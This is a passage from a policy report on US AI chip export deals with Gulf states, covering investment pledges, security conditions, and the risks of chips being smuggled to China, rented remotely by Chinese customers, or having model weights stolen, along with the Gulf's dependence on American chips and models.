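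Qatar waited longest and got the clearest public terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) sets out the total, the split and the end date. It does not name a chip model, whereas the 2025 authorizations were counted in GB300-equivalents. If Qatar takes its 300,000 chips late in the period, it may get newer models and considerably more computing than the table shows. Commerce reserves the American share, 200,000 chips, for data centers "operated by U.S. companies", but Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes them as owned by American companies. A Qatari-owned data center with an American operator would meet only the first description.

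Morningstar's headline figure of 500,000 chips combines Qatar's ceiling with the more than 200,000 chips that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030. Qatar's ceiling is a limit on supply, but the Israeli figure is a forecast of demand because Israel is exempt from the 2023 license requirement.

All the published approvals come with security conditions, which Commerce calls "rigorous" but has described only in outline. The Middle East Institute memo urged the department to publish the conditions so that chipmakers and data center companies would know what they had to build.

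### Matching investment

Of the published terms, only the UAE's tie data centers at home to data centers in America. The UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" US data centers at least as large and as powerful as its own, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). Two news reports describe the requirement differently. Middle East AI News' *UAE, US on verge of 500,000 AI chip annual quota deal* describes a draft in which G42 itself had to build an equivalent American data center for each one in the UAE. The Star reports that the UAE must match the value of its chip shipments with investment.

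If 500,000 GB300s, or about 1 GW, went into operation in Abu Dhabi, the White House version would require Emirati support for another gigawatt in the United States, which would cost about $38 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. But the word "finance" is loose enough that a fund that lent a small part of the money for a site an American company was going to build anyway might count the whole site. Under the draft version, G42 would have had to build the gigawatt itself. The dollar-for-dollar version would cost at most about $26 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt of servers and networking, and the money might not have to go into data centers.

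All three versions would require the UAE to invest far less than it has pledged overall. Even if 500,000 chips arrived every year and the UAE matched their full value, it would invest about $26 billion a year, compared with its general pledge of $140 billion a year.

In 2025 Washington seems to have enforced the link between chip licenses and Emirati investment. A US official told The Star that the first licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, and people familiar with the talks expected later licenses to depend partly on further plans. In July 2026 BIS dropped the license requirement for G42 and eight American companies, so officials can no longer withhold their licenses when Emirati investment is late. Officials could still remove a company from the approved list, and they could ask about G42's investments when it renews its place, which it must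 do by April 2027.

No comparable rule has appeared for Saudi Arabia or Qatar. The AI pact that Qatar signed in Washington in late November 2026 aims only to promote reciprocal investment, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). A memorandum signed alongside it encourages joint investment in mining.

### The pledges and what is known of the spending

The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025, after Sheikh Tahnoon, who founded G42, went to Washington to ask for easier access to Nvidia's chips. Hawkins and colleagues report that the pledge helped his case. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) announced Saudi Arabia's pledge that May, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in November that he would raise it to almost $1 trillion. Qatar's figure is $1.2 trillion,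 though its economy produces somewhat over $200 billion a year. The Commerce Department describes the Qatari deal as an "economic partnership" that includes direct investment, so the figure may also cover trade and other business.

These pledges far exceed earlier investment. The White House put the UAE's total direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. To keep its promise, the UAE would have to invest four times that total every year for ten years. BIS's July 2026 figure of over $1 trillion is hard to reconcile with the White House figure, since investment can hardly have grown almost thirtyfold in three years. Official statistics on direct investment normally count only stakes of at least 10 percent in a company, so BIS may have added the sovereign funds' smaller shareholdings and bonds, or even some of the pledged money.

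The totals also mix different things. The White House announced $200 billion in new deals with the UAE in May 2025 and listed some examples. The examples that have a price come to $78.5 billion:

- $60 billion for oil and gas production by Abu Dhabi's national oil company and three American partners
- $14.5 billion for 28 Boeing aircraft for the airline Etihad
- $4 billion for an aluminum smelter in Oklahoma

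The aircraft are a purchase, although the White House calls them an investment. The list also includes a cloud project with Amazon, but the $181 billion cited for it is a forecast of what it will add to the UAE's own digital economy by 2033.

The White House counted the smelter among the new deals in May, but it had already been announced. Two months earlier, *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says* (Holland and Maccioni) listed it as a new part of the $1.4 trillion pledge and noted that the pledge also included items that were already public. In June 2026 the Emirati owner was still "advancing plans" to build it.

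The UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) is the official answer to doubts about the UAE's investment pledge. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the senior Emirati official responsible for the economic framework, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to review its first year. A progress report showed the UAE "significantly ahead" of its investment targets, and Al Mubarak said the country was exceeding its commitments. The UAE may well be investing faster than planned, but the statement gives neither the targets nor the amount spent, so nobody outside the two governments can use it to check. In October 2025, The Star reported that the UAE had not divided the pledge into specific projects.

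### Gulf money in American AI

Individual investments are easier to follow. The table lists the main ones in AI companies and data centers, based mostly on the buyers' and companies' own announcements.

| Gulf investor | Investment | Date | Amount | Kind of stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | Undisclosed part of a $6.6 billion round | Minority |
| MGX, with BlackRock and Microsoft | Fund for data centers and their power supply | September 2024 | $30 billion target for all investors | Shared |
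| MGX | Stargate data centers in the US | January 2025 | About $7 billion planned | Founding investor |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025 | Undisclosed part of a $13 billion round | Minority |
| MGX, with BlackRock and others | Aligned Data Centers, a US operator | October 2025 | About $40 billion for the whole company | Full ownership by the group |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | Undisclosed part of a $30 billion round | Minority |
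| Humain | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion | Minority, later exchanged for SpaceX shares |

The amounts in the table do not add up to total Gulf spending, because some include other investors' money and others are only planned. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain 2026), for example, describes MGX's $7 billion for Stargate as a planned investment that could grow. Stargate is OpenAI's program to build up to $500 billion of data centers, mainly in the United States, so $7 billion would be just over 1 percent of the planned total. The fund with BlackRock and Microsoft, which Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund joined in 2025, also plans to put most of its money into American sites.

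In March 2025 ADQ, another Abu Dhabi state fund, and the American investment firm Energy Capital Partners announced a $25 billion plan to supply power to US data centers. Economy Middle East's *UAE to invest $1.4 trillion in US economy over 10 years* mentions the plan alongside the national pledge.

The largest Gulf investments have brought the least influence over AI itself. When OpenAI announced Stargate, it gave SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, responsibility for the finances and kept operations for itself. MGX, one of four initial equity investors, got neither role. The group that agreed to buy all of Aligned would control its land, buildings and power contracts, but MGX shares the ownership with American partners, and the tenants would still choose what to run there. The AI developers have announced no board seats or vetoes for their Gulf shareholders.

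Investors can have influence without formal rights. In a July 2025 memo to staff about raising money in the Gulf, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted purely financial investment that gave the investors no control. He conceded that they could still gain soft power, because a company hopes they will invest again in its next round. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars every year has good reason to keep such shareholders happy.

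Some of the money would probably have come without a chip deal. MGX bought into OpenAI five months before the UAE made its pledge, and joined Stargate two months before it. The funds also expect a profit. Unlike an ordinary payment for chips, an investment leaves the investor with an asset, and a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic may turn out to be worth far more than it cost. Under the May 2025 framework, Washington also agreed to work with the UAE on making Emirati investment in the United States more efficient.

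The United States also benefits, because AI companies need more capital than even the largest can easily raise. Brett McGurk, who coordinated Middle East policy at the White House and now advises the network equipment maker Cisco, told an interviewer that he did not know how the United States could win the AI race without rich partners who had plenty of energy. The UAE Embassy quotes him approvingly. Cisco has an interest in the matter, since it is one of the companies working with G42 on the Abu Dhabi campus (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

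### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 made its main concession before Trump returned to office. In February 2024 it said it had sold its shares in Chinese firms, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It had also used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under US sanctions, and it promised to remove its Chinese hardware. Two months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

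Microsoft and G42 signed what the UAE Embassy calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, with binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. They developed it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Hawkins and colleagues say G42's break with Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft's investment. The Biden administration thus got G42 to break with Huawei without spending public money or promising a particular number of chips.

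G42 received its own chip authorization about 19 months after Microsoft's investment. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company had spent more than two years building a record as a reliable partner. Some Pentagon officials had doubted that G42 would cut its ties with China completely, despite repeated assurances from the UAE. The later approvals suggest that the White House and the Commerce Department accepted those assurances, but do not show how thoroughly G42 removed its Chinese equipment.

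The promise binds one company. Huawei went on looking for customers elsewhere in the UAE, though by July 2025 it had found little interest.

### Pax Silica and military cooperation

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that want secure supply chains for AI, from critical minerals and energy to finished semiconductors. The State Department launched it in December 2025. The UAE signed the founding declaration on January 14, 2026, and the UAE Embassy also lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as members.

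On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners, including the UAE, Qatar and Israel, also signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), it sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection. It proposes five working groups, on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience.

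Joining Pax Silica is a small concession compared with a trillion-dollar pledge, and it is only loosely connected to the chip approvals. Humain and G42 got their 2025 authorizations a few weeks before Pax Silica existed. Saudi Arabia is not among the Middle Eastern signatories that Al-Monitor names, yet Humain received the same number of chips as G42. Israel belongs to the group but did not get the UAE's new export status. The timing is more suggestive of a link for Qatar, which signed the San Francisco Declaration eight days before Commerce announced its chip deal.

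Military cooperation is much more clearly connected to chip access, at least for the UAE. In its July 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), BIS listed the military reasons for easing its rules before the commercial ones. It first cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, and credited the UAE with a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. BIS did not say what the UAE did in the operation. The Wall Street Journal also linked the new access to Emirati help in the war, according to a Russian summary, ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026).

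The war probably explains the timing of the change better than its aim. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years. The framework the change put into effect was already a year old.

The UAE also got military benefits. Its new status ended restrictions on American support for its drone programs, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Saudi Arabia, too, got its chips as part of a larger package. The November 2025 authorization came when the crown prince was visiting Washington, a trip on which he secured F-35 fighter jets and a civil nuclear agreement, as Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* reports. Because the governments settled these terms at about the same time, nobody can say exactly what either country gave in return for the chips alone.

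### Complaints about the terms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the Trump administration. Before the president's trip to the Gulf in May 2025, the administration at one stage planned to approve about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE. That number rose to 500,000, and some officials told The Star that the United States had not got enough for the increase, especially on China. Some also thought the agreement lacked detailed security conditions. In Congress, Moolenaar asked for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead.

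Sacks replied that refusing the chips would have helped China. He argued that Biden's restrictions had driven Gulf countries toward Chinese suppliers and that Trump's policy shut those suppliers out. Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers in the UAE and that the agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion.

Huawei had proposed to sell Emirati customers a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, an older model, and to give them remote access to better systems in China. Sacks and his allies treated the offer as a reason to hurry, while other officials concluded from its small size that Huawei could not yet compete. Those officials had the better argument in 2025, because a few thousand old chips were no substitute for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's newest. Washington could probably have asked for more in return, though a long refusal would have given Huawei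 time to improve its offer.

The other complaint concerns the Trump family's business. Investors from the Middle East, including the UAE, agreed to put $500 million into World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company, for a 49 percent stake. Trump's financial disclosure shows $263 million from the sale of a stake in the company, one of his largest sources of income in 2025. When BIS announced the new UAE rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought the stake. She objected that Trump's Commerce Department was now giving G42 license-free chips and promising MGX favorable treatment.

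The Commerce Department did not immediately answer Freifeld's request for comment. Trump had told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his family handled the business.

The payments do not prove that the UAE bought its chip access this way. The war, the investment pledge and the wish to keep Huawei out of the Gulf could each have led the administration to the same decision. But Sheikh Tahnoon, as Warren noted, backs G42 and MGX, which both gained from the July rule, and the president's family took Emirati money before the administration issued the rule.

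## How China could gain access to Gulf chips, and the safeguards against it

China could benefit from the Gulf's data centers in three ways. Smugglers could resell the chips to Chinese buyers. Chinese companies, or their foreign subsidiaries, could rent the chips over the internet. Spies could copy the weights of an American model that runs there. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Most safeguards work against only one or two of these threats. For example, an inspector can check that no chips are missing, but can't tell from that who has been using them.

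### Smuggled chips

A smuggler needs a buyer outside China that looks legitimate and a way to get the servers from that buyer to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the largest case so far, in which US prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company. According to the indictment, that company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying, and brokers moved most of them to China.

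Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 is about a third of China's total AI compute, or 2.6 times the planned first phase of Stargate UAE. The estimate draws on indictments and investigative journalism about chips diverted from the legal supply chain, and on evidence of resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters can find the dealers. Nearly every smuggled chip must be both diverted and resold, so the two kinds of evidence should give roughly the same total.

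Public allegations of chip diversion add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that authorities and journalists have found about 25 percent of the smuggled chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

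For its resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined is 700,000 H100 equivalents.

The diversion side of Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which is partly a guess based on other crimes, such as tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the newsletter ChinaTalk, overlap with Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its resale side, so the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be. Epoch AI counts only chips that physically entered China, and leaves out Chinese customers'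 use of chips in foreign data centers, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

Much of the documented traffic ran through Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, accounts for 111,000 H100e, or 39 percent of the total in public allegations. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. The Supermicro case accounts for another 50 percent, though Epoch AI does not say where the pass-through company was.

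Customs records also point to Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a comparison summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling, because a smuggler has much more reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth only $13.4 million, because C4ADS counted only chips identified by name in the documents.

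Neither group named a Gulf state as a route. That is only mildly reassuring at best, because the Gulf had few advanced chips to divert. G42 and Humain received their first large authorizations in November 2025, just before Epoch AI's count ends. None of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in November 2026 was in the Gulf, but BIS already required licenses there and had little reason to add more requirements.

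The UAE has the kind of busy port that smugglers look for. When BIS eased exports to the country in July 2026, it acknowledged in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) that "illicit procurement networks" might exploit the UAE's new status and its transport links. BIS keeps an export control officer there to work with the Emirati authorities. Hussain describes the UAE's system for controlling goods with both civilian and military uses as the only one in the Gulf. If so, Washington would depend more on its own checks in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

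### Counting the racks

David Sacks, the White House adviser, thought smuggling would be easy to prevent because someone could visit the data center and "count the server racks". *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, quotes Sacks and agrees that people exaggerate the danger of smuggling, since American companies will operate or use most of the chips.

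GB300 racks need so much power and liquid cooling that a buyer in China would have to run them in a specially equipped building. The large Gulf sites are few and visible by satellite. An exporter can also compare a customer's orders with its electricity supply, and question any company that orders far more chips than it can power. The pass-through company in the Supermicro case would have failed that test.

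But the known cases suggest that the risk of diversion is greater before chips are installed. The Supermicro servers went to a company that had no use for most of them, and Megaspeed's missing chips may never have been in the data centers where Nvidia did its count. BIS does not have to approve the intermediaries in a license-free shipment to the UAE, so someone has to check serial numbers when the racks arrive.

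A single inspection is not enough to prevent smuggling either. A Chinese appliance maker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still includes the chips in its list of smuggling cases.

Inspectors also need to look inside the racks, because an operator could remove the servers and leave the cabinets standing. Suppose a dishonest operator emptied 14 of the 1,400 racks in the first phase of Stargate UAE. That would be 1 percent of the site, or about 1,000 chips and 2,500 H100e. An inspector who opened racks at random would have to open about 270 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty one:

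1 − (1 − 270 ÷ 1,400)¹⁴ ≈ 0.95

At a site ten times as large, the inspector would have to open about 2,700 racks to find the same theft. So a theft of a given size becomes harder to detect as a site grows, unless the number of inspectors grows too.

Software could help track the chips. Nvidia has suggested having its chips report their location and configuration, and sharing the data with the US government. Patel and colleagues object that anyone with physical access to a chip can fake its location. A data center's operator has that access, so the software is weakest against a dishonest operator, the case where an inspector would need it most. It would still help against smugglers who lack the skill to alter it.

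### Chips rented by Chinese customers

A Chinese company can use a Gulf data center without moving any chips, as long as it has an account and a way to pay. Since November 2026, a company that wants more than about 760 H100e has also needed either a data center with a US license or a way to hide its own ownership.

Chinese developers could use chips abroad by taking their data to them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home (as cited in Fortune, 2025). That same month, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to an earlier Fortune article (2025). Monitoring shipments would not have stopped the engineers, because the servers they wanted to use were already in Malaysia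 and would stay there.

No published estimate of remote use is comparable to Epoch AI's work on smuggling. The closest figure comes from an unnamed source, cited by Tom's Hardware, who told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies had probably bought hundreds of thousands of chips for their subsidiaries abroad. This is one person's guess, and it includes no separate figure for the Gulf. If it is roughly right, Chinese companies may have obtained as much computing this way as through smuggling. Many of those chips may still be running, since BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) let genuine data center operators keep using theirs.

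Ownership records, payments and login patterns can expose a hidden Chinese customer, but the operator, which sees this evidence first, earns money from that customer. Even an honest and careful company can miss a front company. Patel and colleagues cite TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, which unknowingly made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips because another firm, Sophgo, placed the orders. TSMC had much more to lose from a mistake than a typical cloud company does.

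The risk of a Chinese company renting Gulf chips depends more on the number of customers than on the number of chips. If OpenAI is the only tenant of a building in Abu Dhabi, the landlord has one customer to check, whereas a public cloud with thousands of customers is much harder to police. A Chinese company renting 760 H100 equivalents would use only 0.3 percent of a site as large as Stargate UAE's first phase.

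The riskiest chips are therefore those that Gulf companies buy for their own cloud services. Patel and colleagues call these a tiny part of the whole. But if G42 filled its reported yearly quota with GB300s, it would add about 253,000 H100e a year, nearly as much as all the smuggling publicly alleged through 2025.

### Stolen weights

If OpenAI runs its models in Abu Dhabi, copies of the weights must be stored there too. Patel and colleagues point out that a model can cost billions of dollars to train, yet its weights fit into a few terabytes. A thief might steal them by breaking in over the network, bribing an employee, or tampering with hardware before it reaches the building.

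The clearest warning sign is a large, unexplained flow of data out of the site. With a steady connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy three terabytes in under seven hours. If the operator limited that channel to a hundredth of the speed, the copy would take about four weeks, and someone might notice. Patel and colleagues recommend such limits and advise operators to keep model weights in protected hardware that customers' software cannot reach. They also recommend unannounced inspections, cameras, background checks on staff, and authorized test attacks to find weaknesses before a thief does. Their advice dates from May 2025, a few days after the UAE deal, and does not describe what operators in Abu Dhabi have since done.

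The risk of model theft hardly depends on the number of chips, because even a small site needs a complete copy of a model to run it. A big site is still a more attractive target because it is more likely to run the newest models. It also has more staff to bribe and more outgoing traffic in which to hide a slow leak. American data centers face the same threats, but in the Gulf, American companies also have to trust the host government.

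US export rules do little to protect AI model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule included an export classification for the weights of some models, but BIS never enforced that classification and deleted it in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Protection now depends mainly on the AI companies, the data center operators and any requirements in the unpublished parts of the Gulf deals.

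### What the deals require

The US government has named several kinds of security conditions but has not published their text. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". A year later, the department was slightly more specific about Qatar, listing rules on physical access, remote access and customer identity. It said that earlier deals in the region had similarly strict requirements, and it assigned BIS to monitor compliance.

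| Safeguard | What the public knows | Who checks | Threat it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access rules | Part of the Qatar deal, text unpublished | BIS | Smuggling, stolen weights |
| Remote access rules | Part of the Qatar deal, text unpublished; BIS also publishes a general limit | Operator, then BIS | Chinese customers |
| Customer identity checks | Part of the Qatar deal, text unpublished; BIS also publishes a general duty | Operator, then BIS | Chinese customers |
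| Reporting to the US | A condition for G42 and Humain in 2025, contents unpublished | BIS | Smuggling, perhaps Chinese customers |
| Inspections | No published schedule; BIS has an officer in the UAE | BIS | Smuggling |
| American operators | Two thirds of Qatar's chips; most of the UAE's, according to Sacks | The operators themselves, under US law | All three |
| Location checks | No published requirement in any Gulf deal | Nobody in public | Smuggling |

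Washington has been more open about the conditions for some chip sales to China than about those for the Gulf. In January 2026, BIS began judging applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, and published its conditions. They include independent testing in the United States, customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) asked Commerce that same month to publish the Gulf conditions. Some details may need to stay secret, since a published inspection schedule would help a cheat, but that hardly justifies withholding the standards themselves. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether the standards are "rigorous".

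Under the UAE's new status, G42 no longer needs a license, so BIS cannot use one to impose conditions. The July rule sets no security standard, inspection schedule or regular reporting duty for chips G42 receives without a license. BIS's general end-use controls still apply, and the US and UAE governments may have kept stricter terms in their 2025 framework or in private agreements with G42. If they did not, G42 now has fewer obligations than when it was allowed only 35,000 chips.

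Having American companies run the data centers is probably the strongest publicly known safeguard. A company such as Microsoft has its own security staff and would risk its whole business, not just one site, by helping China. But the operator may not control the freight company that delivered the computers, and American companies also have spies and careless people among their staff.

Location checks are still mostly a proposal, and the Chip Security Act, which would require them, has not become law. Hussain cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put trackers in some shipments with a high risk of diversion, and suggests making trackers an official part of the US–UAE arrangement. Under this plan, the UAE would also report on the state of the chips after every shipment, and the size of future shipments would depend on its record. These conditions would have been easier to enforce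 when every G42 shipment needed a license, as was the case until July.

### What a breach would cost

Neither government has published specific penalties for breaking the Gulf conditions, but general ones could apply. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which would cut it off from much American technology, and can lower the status of a country that tolerates evasion of the November rule. Individuals can face criminal charges, as in the Supermicro case.

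A large Gulf company caught smuggling chips would be hurt most by losing access to future ones. 1,000 GB300s cost roughly $50 million, based on Epoch AI's general estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so reselling them would earn a profit of about $25 million to $50 million. G42's reported quota for a single year would cost over $5 billion, and the company is planning its business around chips that only Washington can approve. G42 would therefore be risking far more than it could gain.

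A freight broker, a shell company in Dubai or a badly paid technician could still be tempted, since $25 million is a fortune to any of them and they have no quota to lose. Chinese intelligence would not care about the resale price if it wanted a model's weights. The threat to stop shipments gives the Gulf governments and their national companies a strong reason to watch such people, but it works only if someone discovers the breach.

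How much of the damage the US can undo also depends on how China gains access. An operator can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes, although the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Smuggled chips lose value over several years as newer ones appear. The US cannot take back stolen model weights, which the thief can copy freely and use until a better model makes them obsolete.

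## Whether the Gulf states are now tied to the United States in AI

The threat to stop chip shipments works only if Gulf governments have no other good supplier. Some analysts believe the deals have gone further than that and drawn the region into an American camp. In May 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that they would pull Abu Dhabi and Riyadh "further into the U.S. orbit" if Washington enforced tight security. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, writes that a "U.S.-Gulf tech axis" is consolidating. These phrases are too vague to test, but they combine three narrower claims, any of which could be true without the others:

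- Chips: Gulf governments could not fill their planned data centers without American permission.
- Clouds and models: Gulf banks, ministries and developers could not keep working if American companies cut them off.
- Politics: Gulf governments turn down Chinese technology, or follow Washington, even when it costs them something.

### Dependence on American chips

The claim about chips is true. Humain has several suppliers, but they are all American. According to Patel and colleagues, it planned in May 2025 to install up to 500 MW each of AMD and Nvidia equipment over five years, and signed a non-binding agreement with Qualcomm. Having several suppliers protects Humain if Nvidia runs short, but the Commerce Department could still refuse to license the exports.

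Huawei is the obvious alternative. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written in mid-2025, cites reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips for Huawei in 2024. It expected SMIC to make 300,000 more in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. Even if each of those 400,000 chips had matched an Nvidia H100, which is generous, Huawei's entire output for 2025 would have equaled about a third of the UAE's reported ceiling for one year:

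400,000 ÷ 1,260,000 ≈ 0.32

Chinese customers alone probably wanted more chips than that.

Huawei can supply small sites, though. In May 2025 Malaysia announced a deployment of 3,000 Ascend chips, the first outside China, and Huawei offered Emirati customers a similar number that year. A few thousand chips are enough to run a Chinese AI model for several ministries, while a gigawatt campus needs about 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Just Security suggests that Beijing may hope to win users over to Chinese technology with small clusters.

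Buying from Huawei is also legally risky. Patel and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued guidance in May 2025 treating the use of Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world as an export control violation. G42, whose approval expires in April 2027, would struggle to justify such a purchase.

These production figures are more than a year old, and Huawei's position could improve. According to a Middle East Institute report on a shared Gulf "AI stack" (everything from chips to applications), Huawei's chips were two to three years behind the best American ones, but Beijing might close the gap in a few years.

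Egypt was a recent test of Huawei's appeal in the region. Before Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid to build Egypt's data center. Washington made a rival offer and seems to have won, judging by *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). A Gulf government could therefore benefit from a Huawei bid it never meant to accept.

### Dependence on American clouds and models

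American cloud companies already dominate the Saudi data center market, according to Patel and colleagues, and Amazon has a $5 billion agreement with Humain. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* describes how Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 disrupted banking and payments. A deliberate American shutdown of the same services could have a similar effect.

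Using an American cloud also exposes data to the US government. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can use legal process to demand data from an American company even if it stores the data in Riyadh. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that this includes records of customers' questions to an AI system. Those questions can reveal a national oil company's production forecasts, if it uses AI to plan its trading, or the emergencies a ministry is preparing for.

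The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. The order applied worldwide and even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

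tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reported that developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi also lost access to the models, though older Claude models still worked. On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted some trusted organizations from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On June 30, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

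An American company had reportedly warned officials that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The order was not aimed at the Gulf, but foreign governments saw that a similar one could be used against them in a political dispute. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people had already called this American power a "kill switch".

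The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown says that treating access to a model as an export is novel, and notes that three BIS opinions had supported the opposite view. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic still turned the models off without waiting for a court to rule, and a Gulf ministry that relied on them would have had to find a replacement that day.

Gulf developers can protect themselves against being cut off by using open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone with enough chips run a copy. Neither the model's developer nor the US government can turn off a copy already running on someone else's machines. Two of the Gulf's most prominent AI developers have built on Chinese open-weight models. Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, working with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras, based its K2 Think model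 on Alibaba's Qwen.

Humain went further and commissioned a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax developed the 428-billion-parameter humain-m3 by further training its own MiniMax-M3 model on more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic text, and Humain released it in September 2026. According to GDN Online, Humain says humain-m3 got the highest average score on seven Arabic benchmarks among the leading models it tested.

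Humain wants to be able to replace such models easily. Middle East AI News describes a platform on which customers can switch models without rebuilding their systems. Switching may be harder in practice, because Humain would have to repeat the Arabic training for any new base model. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* warns of similar difficulties once governments build Chinese models into public services.

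There seem to be no public figures on how much of the Gulf's AI use relies on Chinese models, but these two examples show that buying American chips does not commit a buyer to American models. Humain's announced chip suppliers are American, so a Chinese model for Saudi ministries may well run on chips that Washington licensed. The Gulf could lose access to the best American models and still have usable ones, but it has no comparable substitute for American chips.

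### What Chinese companies still run

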